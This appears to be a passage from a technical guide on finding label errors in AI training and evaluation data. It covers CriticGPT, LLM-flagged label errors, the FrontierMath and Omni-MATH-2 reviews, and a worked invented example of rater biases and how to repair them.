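An *AI critic* is a language model that reads an approved answer, or an item and its label, and lists the faults it finds. Unlike a label-error detector, it does not need to be trained on the suspect labels, and it gives a reason that a person can check. For example, if five raters have approved an answer saying the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a critic may object that the wall is only a few metres wide, too narrow to see from there. A reviewer who shared the misconception can then look this up. But critics also flag correct content and miss errors, so an audit has to measure both kinds of mistake.

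### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT quotes a passage of the answer and comments on it. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also greatly exaggerated a minor issue by warning that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities.

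To train a critic, somebody has to know what a good critique would say. OpenAI arranged this by planting the faults.

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although it did not strictly enforce this.
2. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug.
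3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. In use, a search procedure generates 28 critiques of each answer and keeps the one with the highest value of (reward model's score) + c × (number of passages quoted). A larger c selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and also contain more invented ones.

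Contractors agreed with one another much more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did far worse in OpenAI's automated tests.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to another contractor's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors had already caught all the ChatGPT bugs, so results on them can't show whether a critic finds the errors that people miss. To test that, OpenAI used answers that people had approved.

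### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they fell outside CriticGPT's training. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

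The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The critic chose the answers behind the 24%. If the critic is any good, those answers are worse than average, and a second contractor would have marked down more than 6% of them without help.

The total number of errors found also depends on how many answers the critic flagged, which the paper does not report. If a second contractor reread 10,000 "flawless" answers, they would mark down about 600. Reviewers with critiques would mark down 24% of the flagged answers, so they would exceed 600 only if the critic flagged more than 2,500. With fewer flags, using the critic saves reviewers' time but finds fewer bad answers than having a second contractor reread everything.

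An experiment could separate the critic's choice of answers from the effect of its text. Reviewers would see a random half of the flagged answers without the critique. Suppose the critic flags a quarter of all answers, and the results look like this:

| | Marked down without a critique | Marked down with the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers (25%) | 14% | 24% |
| Other answers (75%) | 3.3% | Not tested |
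| All answers | 6% | |

The critic's selection would then account for the rise from 6% to 14%, and reading the critique would account for the rise from 14% to 24%. The 14% and the 3.3% are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what the real split was.

The remaining ten points are hard to interpret. They may be the systematic errors the audit is looking for, since a second contractor who shares the first one's misconception will approve the answer again until somebody points out the fault. They may also come from reviewers who believed a false objection. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that bugs the critic invents could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

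The result would change a lot if reviewers accepted even a small share of wrong objections. The table shows how to interpret the 24% at different rates of accepting wrong objections, assuming reviewers accept 80% of correct ones.

| Wrong objections that reviewers accept | Flagged answers with a real fault | Downgrades that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 20% | 7% | 22% |

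When OpenAI gave contractors a draft critique from CriticGPT and asked them to write their own, they commonly deleted some of the model's comments. The resulting critiques contained fewer invented faults and quibbles than the model's alone. Compared with critiques people wrote unaided, they contained more of both but were much more complete.

In one experiment, OpenAI could check whether reviewers were right. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution but had sampled the critic only once. Audits of difficult material will probably run into the same problem, though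 critics from 2024 are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### Models flag and experts decide

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, the task was to judge whether a text is consistent with its source. Four language models, each with four different prompts, gave a probability for each label, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. When the averaged verdict contradicted the original label, two experts labelled the example independently. They worked in shuffled order and saw neither the original label nor the models' output, so the models' output could not sway them. They then discussed the cases on which they differed.

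One source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and a chatbot's reply said "She is the nominee in 2016." The reply was labeled inconsistent in the data set. The models were 98% confident that it was consistent, and the experts agreed with the models.

| Data set (160 examples each) | Models contradict the label | Label wrong according to experts | Share of flags that were right |
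|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC, fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models flagged 182 of 640 labels, and 84 of those flags were right. More than two thirds of the flags made with over 95% confidence were right, so a project with little expert time could start with those. The experts are two of the paper's authors, and they agreed on only 76% of the examples before discussing them and 93% afterwards, so some of the 84 are arguable.

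Where the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it as the gold label without asking an expert. The error rates therefore leave out every mistake that the models and the original raters shared. This also inflates the models' scores, because correcting a flagged label can only raise the score of the models that flagged it, and a wrong label that they accept still counts as a correct answer. Their averaged verdict matched 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. If 5% of the 458 unflagged labels were also wrong, the verdict would match 81% of the true labels, and the share of wrong labels in the collection would rise from 13% to 17%.

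Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on other examples from the same data sets, fell from second place to eighth. Like the RVL-CDIP models in the previous section, it had presumably earned credit for reproducing errors in the original labels.

### FrontierMath, before and after an AI review

The largest recent success for AI critics was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. Solving one typically takes an expert hours or days. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample (see the section on expert re-annotation) and found errors in about one problem in 20.

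Later estimates were similar. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the original release came with an estimated error rate of 7%. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a deliberately cautious figure.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addresses errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

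| | Before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

So a random sample checked by qualified people had put the error rate at about an eighth of the later figure of 42%. Chance cannot explain the gap, because if 42% of the problems had been faulty and reviewers had recognised every fault, even a sample of 20 would have contained at most one error only about once in 3,500 tries. Part of the gap may come from differences in what was counted. The 2026 figure may include small corrections that a reviewer in 2024 would not have counted as errors, and the collection had grown in the meantime.

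The rest is probably error that the second reviewers missed. Someone who checks a solution by reading it can make the same mistake as its author, and few reviewers will spend two days solving a problem from scratch. A model can attempt every problem many times and compare its answers with the official one. This is a guess about why the AI review did better, because Epoch AI's notices don't describe how it worked. They also don't include the number of flags that the human reviewers rejected. The final 42% is higher than the third that the AI review flagged, so either people found errors it had missed, or the 42% includes non-fatal errors.

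The errors had already affected a conclusion. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that all the models it had tested would together solve less than 70% of Tiers 1–3, even with repeated attempts. It attributed 10% of the problems going unsolved to faults in the problems, and took the other 20% to be beyond those models. But 43% of these problems contain errors, and a model that solves a problem correctly scores nothing if the official answer is wrong, so some of that 20% must be in doubt.

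### Why critics miss errors

A critic can inherit the raters' beliefs through its training. OpenAI drew CriticGPT's trainers from the same pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. A contractor who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will never insert that claim as an error for the critic to find. If the critic objects to the claim anyway, she will probably mark the objection as a "fake problem", one of the faults on OpenAI's rating form, and the reward model will learn to score such objections lower. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. They also noticed that after reinforcement learning the critic omitted many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

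The critic may also have been trained on the suspect labels, since public data sets end up in language models' training text. A model that has memorised a wrong label will tend to repeat it, so the critic would flag too few errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* mentions this as a possible limitation of its own flags.

Using a second model as a critic helps less than one might hope. Of the 165 FrontierMath problems that models had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two of Epoch AI's six groups of runs. Thirty-two attempts by GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, was the exception, with 14 problems that no other model solved. These are shared successes rather than shared errors, but they suggest that models from different companies have much the same knowledge. A critic that can look things up may add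 more than a critic from another company.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, give an example of two models making the same mistake. They revised Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems, into Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and set aside 247 that an automatic judge cannot grade properly, such as requests for a proof. Omni-Judge, a small model built for Omni-MATH, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then each judged whether five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems matched the official ones.

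The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined a random 100 of these. In 14, the problem or the official answer was faulty. Leaving those out, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, which works out to 81 of 84. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the official answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

The 96.4% is Omni-Judge's error rate on the disagreements over one model's answers, not on all its verdicts. Scaled up, the 81 cases imply about 270 wrong verdicts among 4,181, or 6.5%, not counting answers that both judges misjudged. That was still enough to change which model came first. Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with 83.4% under Omni-Judge and first with 89.9% under GPT-5 mini. The gap between the judges' scores for Gemini grew from 3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12 on the hardest.

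The same paper shows that searching for disagreements between judges misses errors they share. Sixty-one of the set-aside problems had a picture in the original contest. GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer 28 of these, and the mathematicians confirmed that it did. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so reviewing only the cases where the judges differed would have found one of the 28.

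The judges were told to compare each answer with the official one, and "I need the diagram" does not match "23", so they didn't necessarily share a false belief. An instruction to trust the official answer also stops a judge from finding errors in it. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave an infinite family of pairs that includes 9 and 2, a correct pair because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it did not match the list. Omni-Judge accepted it, though for bad reasons. A critic that audits human labels should therefore solve the item before it sees the label.

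Models may also favour writing that resembles their own. Language-model judges favour headings and bullet points much more than people do, as described earlier, so a critic may find fewer faults in an answer that looks like its own work. The Omni-MATH-2 scores show no sign of a judge favouring a related model. Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini raised GPT-5's score by only 1 point, against 6.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 5.5 for DeepSeek v3.2. But a final answer to a mathematics problem leaves little room for style, so the result may not carry over to essays or advice.

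Human reviewers can reintroduce errors that models share if they consult those models before making the final judgment. In the Omni-MATH-2 audit, the mathematicians checking GPT-5's answers consulted a council of language models that included GPT-5 for at least some hard cases. This is reasonable when a proof settles the question, but otherwise the council's agreement may only repeat the error.

### Measuring what a critic misses

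In all the studies above, people review cases where a model objected or two models disagreed. To estimate how many errors remain, a project also has to have people review other cases, without telling them which cases were flagged.

1. Plant errors in a small number of approved answers before the critic runs. The people who plant them should not be the ones who will review them.
2. Have the critic answer each question itself before it sees the approved answer, then record whether it objects.
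3. Draw a random sample of the answers it flagged and a random sample of those it passed. Add the planted errors, and shuffle everything.
4. Have experts judge each answer without the original label, the critic's comment or any sign of whether the critic flagged it.
5. Show the experts a critique of every answer and let them change their verdict only if they can point to evidence, such as a calculation or a reference work. For answers that the critic passed, make it write its best objection anyway. OpenAI's search procedure already forces comments in this way.

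The last step lets experts benefit from a critique while keeping its influence on them visible. It also gives the passed answers the same scrutiny as the flagged ones. If the experts saw critiques only for flagged answers, they would find more of the errors there, and the critic would look better than it is. Many of the forced objections will be wrong, so the share that experts accept without good evidence also measures how easily the experts are persuaded.

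Suppose a critic flags 2,000 of 10,000 approved answers, and experts check 500.

| | Answers | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |
| Passed | 8,000 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 320 |

Auditing only the flagged answers would find 600 errors. Including the 300 control items raises the estimate to 920, which implies that the critic missed about 35% of the errors. Only 12 of the control items contained errors, so the 95% interval for the error rate among passed answers runs from about 2% to 7%. The critic may therefore have missed anywhere from a fifth to nearly half of the errors. Reviewing more control items would narrow this range, but reviewers would find few errors for their effort, since about 96% of these items are fine.

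Using planted errors takes less work, because the project already knows where they are and needs no expert to confirm them. If the critic flags 90 of 100 planted errors, its miss rate on them is 10%. In the example, its miss rate on real errors is 35%, so the planted ones must have been easier to spot. Planted errors can also be harder to spot than real ones. OpenAI's contractors chose bugs that an existing critic tended to miss, and these were harder for people to catch than the bugs ChatGPT had made by itself. A miss rate from planted errors is therefore most useful for comparing critics, or for noticing that a critic consistently misses one kind of error.

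Models can be surprisingly bad at noticing planted faults when nobody asks them to look. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark with 99 problems that contain contradictions or lack a clear answer. A model gets credit on these only for naming the flaw. The best model, GLM-5, did so on just under half of them, and the Qwen3 models on less than 3%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on sound problems but did not bring the same improvement on flawed ones. The models were trying to solve the problems, and might do better if told to look for faults. Even so, a critic's score on ordinary questions doesn't show how well it finds flaws, so it also needs to be tested on flawed questions.

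The planted errors should include some that raters would believe. Random slips, such as a wrong digit or a swapped name, test whether the critic checks details, but most raters would catch them too. To test for shared errors, the project can take popular misconceptions from reference works and write them into otherwise sound answers in the confident tone that raters tend to trust. If the critic and the raters both accept the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space, the critic's failure to flag similar claims is very little evidence that they are true.

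## One dataset put through every test

This section uses an invented example, so we know the exact size of every fault and can compare it with what each test finds. A company has 50,000 preference pairs for a chatbot. It employs 300 raters, 100 each in Leeds, Bristol and Toronto, and three randomly chosen raters judge each pair. The label should record which answer better serves the person who asked. Factual errors matter most, and length doesn't matter by itself.

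On a pair without a fault, each rater independently picks the better answer 85% of the time. The company does not know that its data also contain three faults:

- (a) In 6% of pairs, the more confident answer is false, and each rater picks it 95% of the time.
- (b) The instructions ask for "thorough" answers, which moves choices 10 points towards the longer answer. Raters are then right 95% of the time when the longer answer is better and 75% of the time when the shorter one is. Each case makes up half of the ordinary pairs.
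- (c) In 5% of pairs, one answer is in Yorkshire dialect, because the user wrote that way, and the other is in standard English. The dialect answer is better half the time. Raters in Leeds and Bristol judge these pairs as well as any others. Raters in Toronto pick the dialect answer only 45% of the time when it is better and 5% of the time when it is worse.

To keep the arithmetic simple, no pair has more than one fault.

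| Kind of pair | Number | Wrong majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer is false (a) | 3,000 | 2,980 (99%) |
| Ordinary pairs under the "thorough" instruction (b) | 44,500 | 3,640 (8%) |
| One answer in dialect (c) | 2,500 | 290 (12%) |
| All | 50,000 | 6,910 (14%) |

Ordinary pairs would have about 2,700 wrong labels even with neutral instructions. The instruction adds about 940 more and makes most of the errors favour the longer answer (3,480 of 3,640).

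### What the stored votes show

Two raters agree on 77% of pairs. Without the three faults they would agree on 74.5%, so the faults slightly raise agreement. Agreement is highest, at 90.5%, on pairs with a false, confident answer, and all three raters choose the same answer in 86% of those pairs. A company that kept only unanimous pairs as its "clean" data would therefore keep most of the pairs affected by fault (a).

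A pattern search finds that longer answers win 59% of votes. In the 10,000 pairs where one answer is clearly more confident, that answer wins 63.5%. Dialect answers win 42%, though an automatic search might not produce a feature for dialect, which appears in one pair in twenty. None of these figures proves an error. The more confident answer should win only 35% of those 10,000 pairs, but the company can't learn that from the votes.

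Comparing the three offices reveals fault (c). Toronto raters choose the dialect answer 25% of the time, while raters in the other two offices choose it 50% of the time. If two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on this 25-point gap is about 3 points. The offices do not differ on faults (a) or (b), because raters in all three believe the same false claims and work from the same instructions.

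DIF analysis can check whether Toronto raters simply dislike informal writing. It matches raters on how often they choose the more informal of two standard-English answers. Each pair has only about one vote per office, so the analyst pools the 2,500 dialect pairs. In this example the gap remains after matching, and a Toronto rater's odds of choosing the dialect answer are a third of those of a matched rater in another office. That is a delta of 2.6, which counts as large DIF.

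If the company had stored rater numbers but not offices, it could estimate how each rater responds to dialect, as Movva and colleagues do for formatting and other features. Each rater has judged about 25 dialect pairs. A list of everyone who chose the dialect answer nine times or fewer would include about 93 of the 100 Toronto raters and 23 of the other 200. Someone would still have to notice that most of these 116 raters work in Toronto.

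A label-error detector trained on the majority labels does badly on fault (a). If the model learns which claims raters accept, it gives the wrong labels a probability of about 99%, and the pairs it flags most strongly in this group are the 22 that the majority labelled correctly. If it learns only that confident answers tend to win, it gives the wrong labels about 65%, which is still too high for the detector to flag them. The detector does better on fault (b). Among pairs where the shorter answer is better, 84% of the labels are right, so a model that can recognise the better answer will flag the other 16%.

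### What new evidence shows

An AI critic can find fault (a) if it can look things up. Suppose it flags 80% of the false, confident answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of all other pairs. That makes 2,400 correct flags and 2,350 wrong ones. A critic that relies on memory and has the same misconceptions might make only 600 correct flags and still make 2,350 wrong ones, so about one flag in five would be right. Neither critic gives reliable evidence about faults (b) and (c), where the raters' mistake is not about a fact.

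To test the instructions, the company recruits 120 new raters, 40 in each office. In each office, a randomly chosen half of the raters gets the old wording, and the other half gets a version without the word "thorough". Each rater judges 50 pairs. The longer answer wins 59% of votes under the old wording and 50% under the new one, a difference of 9 points with a margin of error of about 5 points. At least one version is therefore off by 4.5 points or more. Faults (a) and (c) are the same under both versions.

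The company tests the other suspected causes by rewriting items. It translates dialect answers into standard English without changing their content. This changes Toronto's choices but not the other offices', so Toronto's raters were reacting to the dialect itself and not to something else about those answers. Restating false answers more cautiously might cut their share of votes from 95% to, say, 70%. That would show that tone sways raters, but not that the answers are false.

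For the remaining test, the expert sample, the company draws 400 pairs at random from all 50,000. Two experts judge each pair with access to reference works and without seeing the votes, and a third settles disagreements. The company needs more than one judgment per pair because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, one label per item from a reviewer of unknown reliability is generally not enough to determine how accurate a collection is.

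The experts should overturn about 55 labels, or 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 17%. About 24 of the 55 are cases of fault (a), although chance could put that number anywhere from 15 to 33. In about 21 of the 24, all three raters had agreed on the wrong answer. Independent mistakes would produce only one or two unanimous errors in the whole sample.

Another 29 or so overturned labels are on ordinary pairs, and 28 of those favour the longer answer. The experts can therefore see the effect of fault (b), but they can't tell whether the instructions or the raters' own taste caused it. Fault (c) is very hard to detect, because the sample contains about 20 dialect pairs and only two of them have wrong labels.

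Experts can miss false answers too. If they recognised only 80% of them, they would find 19 cases and estimate the fault at 4.8% of pairs. The company could correct the estimate to 6% (4.8/0.8) if it had measured the 80% on cases with a settled answer.

| Test | (a) Confident and false | (b) Instructions favour length | (c) One office marks down dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Hidden, and agreement rises | Hidden, and agreement rises | Hidden |
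| Pattern search | Confident answers win 63.5%, right or wrong | Longer answers win 59%, right or wrong | Dialect answers win 42%, if anyone looks |
| Group comparison and DIF | No gap | No gap | 25-point gap |
| Detector trained on the labels | Missed | Some wrong labels, not the cause | Some wrong labels, not the cause |
| AI critic that checks facts | Most cases, with as many false alarms | Nothing reliable | Nothing reliable |
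| New instructions | No change | 9-point drop | No change |
| Rewritten items | Tone sways raters | Padding sways raters | Dialect sways one office |
| 400 random pairs to experts | About 24 cases | About 28 errors, cause unknown | About 2 errors |

### An order for the tests

The pattern search, the group comparison and the detector use votes the company already has, and running a critic takes only computing time. An experiment like the one on the instructions needs 6,000 new votes. Testing 32 candidate features that way would take 192,000 votes, more than the 150,000 in the original data set, while testing only length, tone and dialect takes 18,000. So the company runs the searches first, then uses experiments to test the features they flag.

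The searches can miss errors, however. If the false answers had been no more confident than the true ones, the pattern search would have found nothing about tone, the offices would still have agreed, and the detector would still have passed the labels. If the critic had also shared the misconceptions, only the experts would have found the fault. They could find it because every pair was equally likely to be sent to them, whether or not anyone had a reason to doubt it.

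The company should therefore draw the 400 pairs on the first day, before any search can influence the choice, and let the experts work while the other tests run. If two experts each judge every pair, at ten minutes a judgment, they need about 133 hours in all. If the company sent them 400 disputed pairs instead, they would see about 10 cases of fault (a) rather than 24.

The random sample can also be used to evaluate the other tests. If the critic flags 19 of the 24 answers the experts judged false, it catches about 80% of false answers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 91%.

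The searches also help the company choose pairs for the experts to review. Once the group comparison suggests a problem with dialect, the company draws 200 extra dialect pairs at random. About 23 will have wrong labels, and in about 20 of those the raters rejected a dialect answer that was better. The comparison between offices had shown only that they differed, but these pairs show that Toronto was in error. When estimating the overall error rate, the analyst gives the extra pairs less weight, as in any stratified sample.

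### Choosing the repair

Fault (a) requires relabelling. Better instructions won't help raters who sincerely believe the false claim. Reversing labels in bulk doesn't work either. Movva and colleagues improved a reward model that way, but in their case a feature closely matched the unwanted choices. Here confidence is a poor guide to which labels have the fault. If the company reversed every label that favours a clearly more confident answer, it would repair about 3,260 labels and break about 3,210.

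Instead, experts should review the 4,750 pairs that the critic flagged. With one expert per pair, that takes about 790 hours, compared with more than 8,000 for the whole collection. The order matters if time runs out, because McAleese and colleagues found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the share of invented problems. A perfect review would correct about 2,380 labels and leave about 600 cases of fault (a) that the critic missed.

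For fault (b), the repair depends on what the company uses the labels for. If it only wants to know how often longer answers deserve to win, it can correct the majority labels' estimate of 56.6%. In the expert sample, the majority labels overstate the rate by 6.6 points, so the corrected estimate is 50%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. With the experts' labels alone, the margin would be 4.9 points.

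Training a reward model requires correct labels on individual pairs, and the split votes help find the wrong ones. The longer answer won by two votes to one on about 6,350 pairs, and about half of those labels are wrong. These pairs account for 90% of the wrong labels that favour length on ordinary pairs. Collecting three new votes on each, under new instructions, would take about 19,000 votes and cut the errors on ordinary pairs from 3,640 to about 880. Relabelling only the split pairs would fail for fault (a), where the raters rarely split.

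The new instructions should drop the word "thorough" and state how length counts. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a usable rule from an audit of answer pairs. Annotators judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were otherwise tied. They could also record a tie, or say that both answers were bad or that they could not judge. The company's raters lack the reference answer those annotators had, so "correctness first" would lead them back to the confident false answer in the pairs with fault (a).

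For fault (c), the company can replace the 2,500 votes that Toronto raters cast on dialect pairs with new votes from Leeds and Bristol. This lowers the number of wrong labels on those pairs from about 290 to 150. Toronto's other 47,500 votes are as good as the other raters', so the company can keep them. The instructions should also say that an answer is not worse for being in the user's own dialect.

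If the reviewers make no mistakes, about 1,630 labels, or 3.3%, would still be wrong after all three repairs. To check this, the company needs a new random sample, because it chose its repairs partly by looking at the first 400 pairs, and those pairs now have expert labels. Reusing them would make the collection look cleaner than it is. A second sample of 400 should contain about 13 wrong labels. If it contains 30, either the repairs did not work as planned or the data have a fourth fault.
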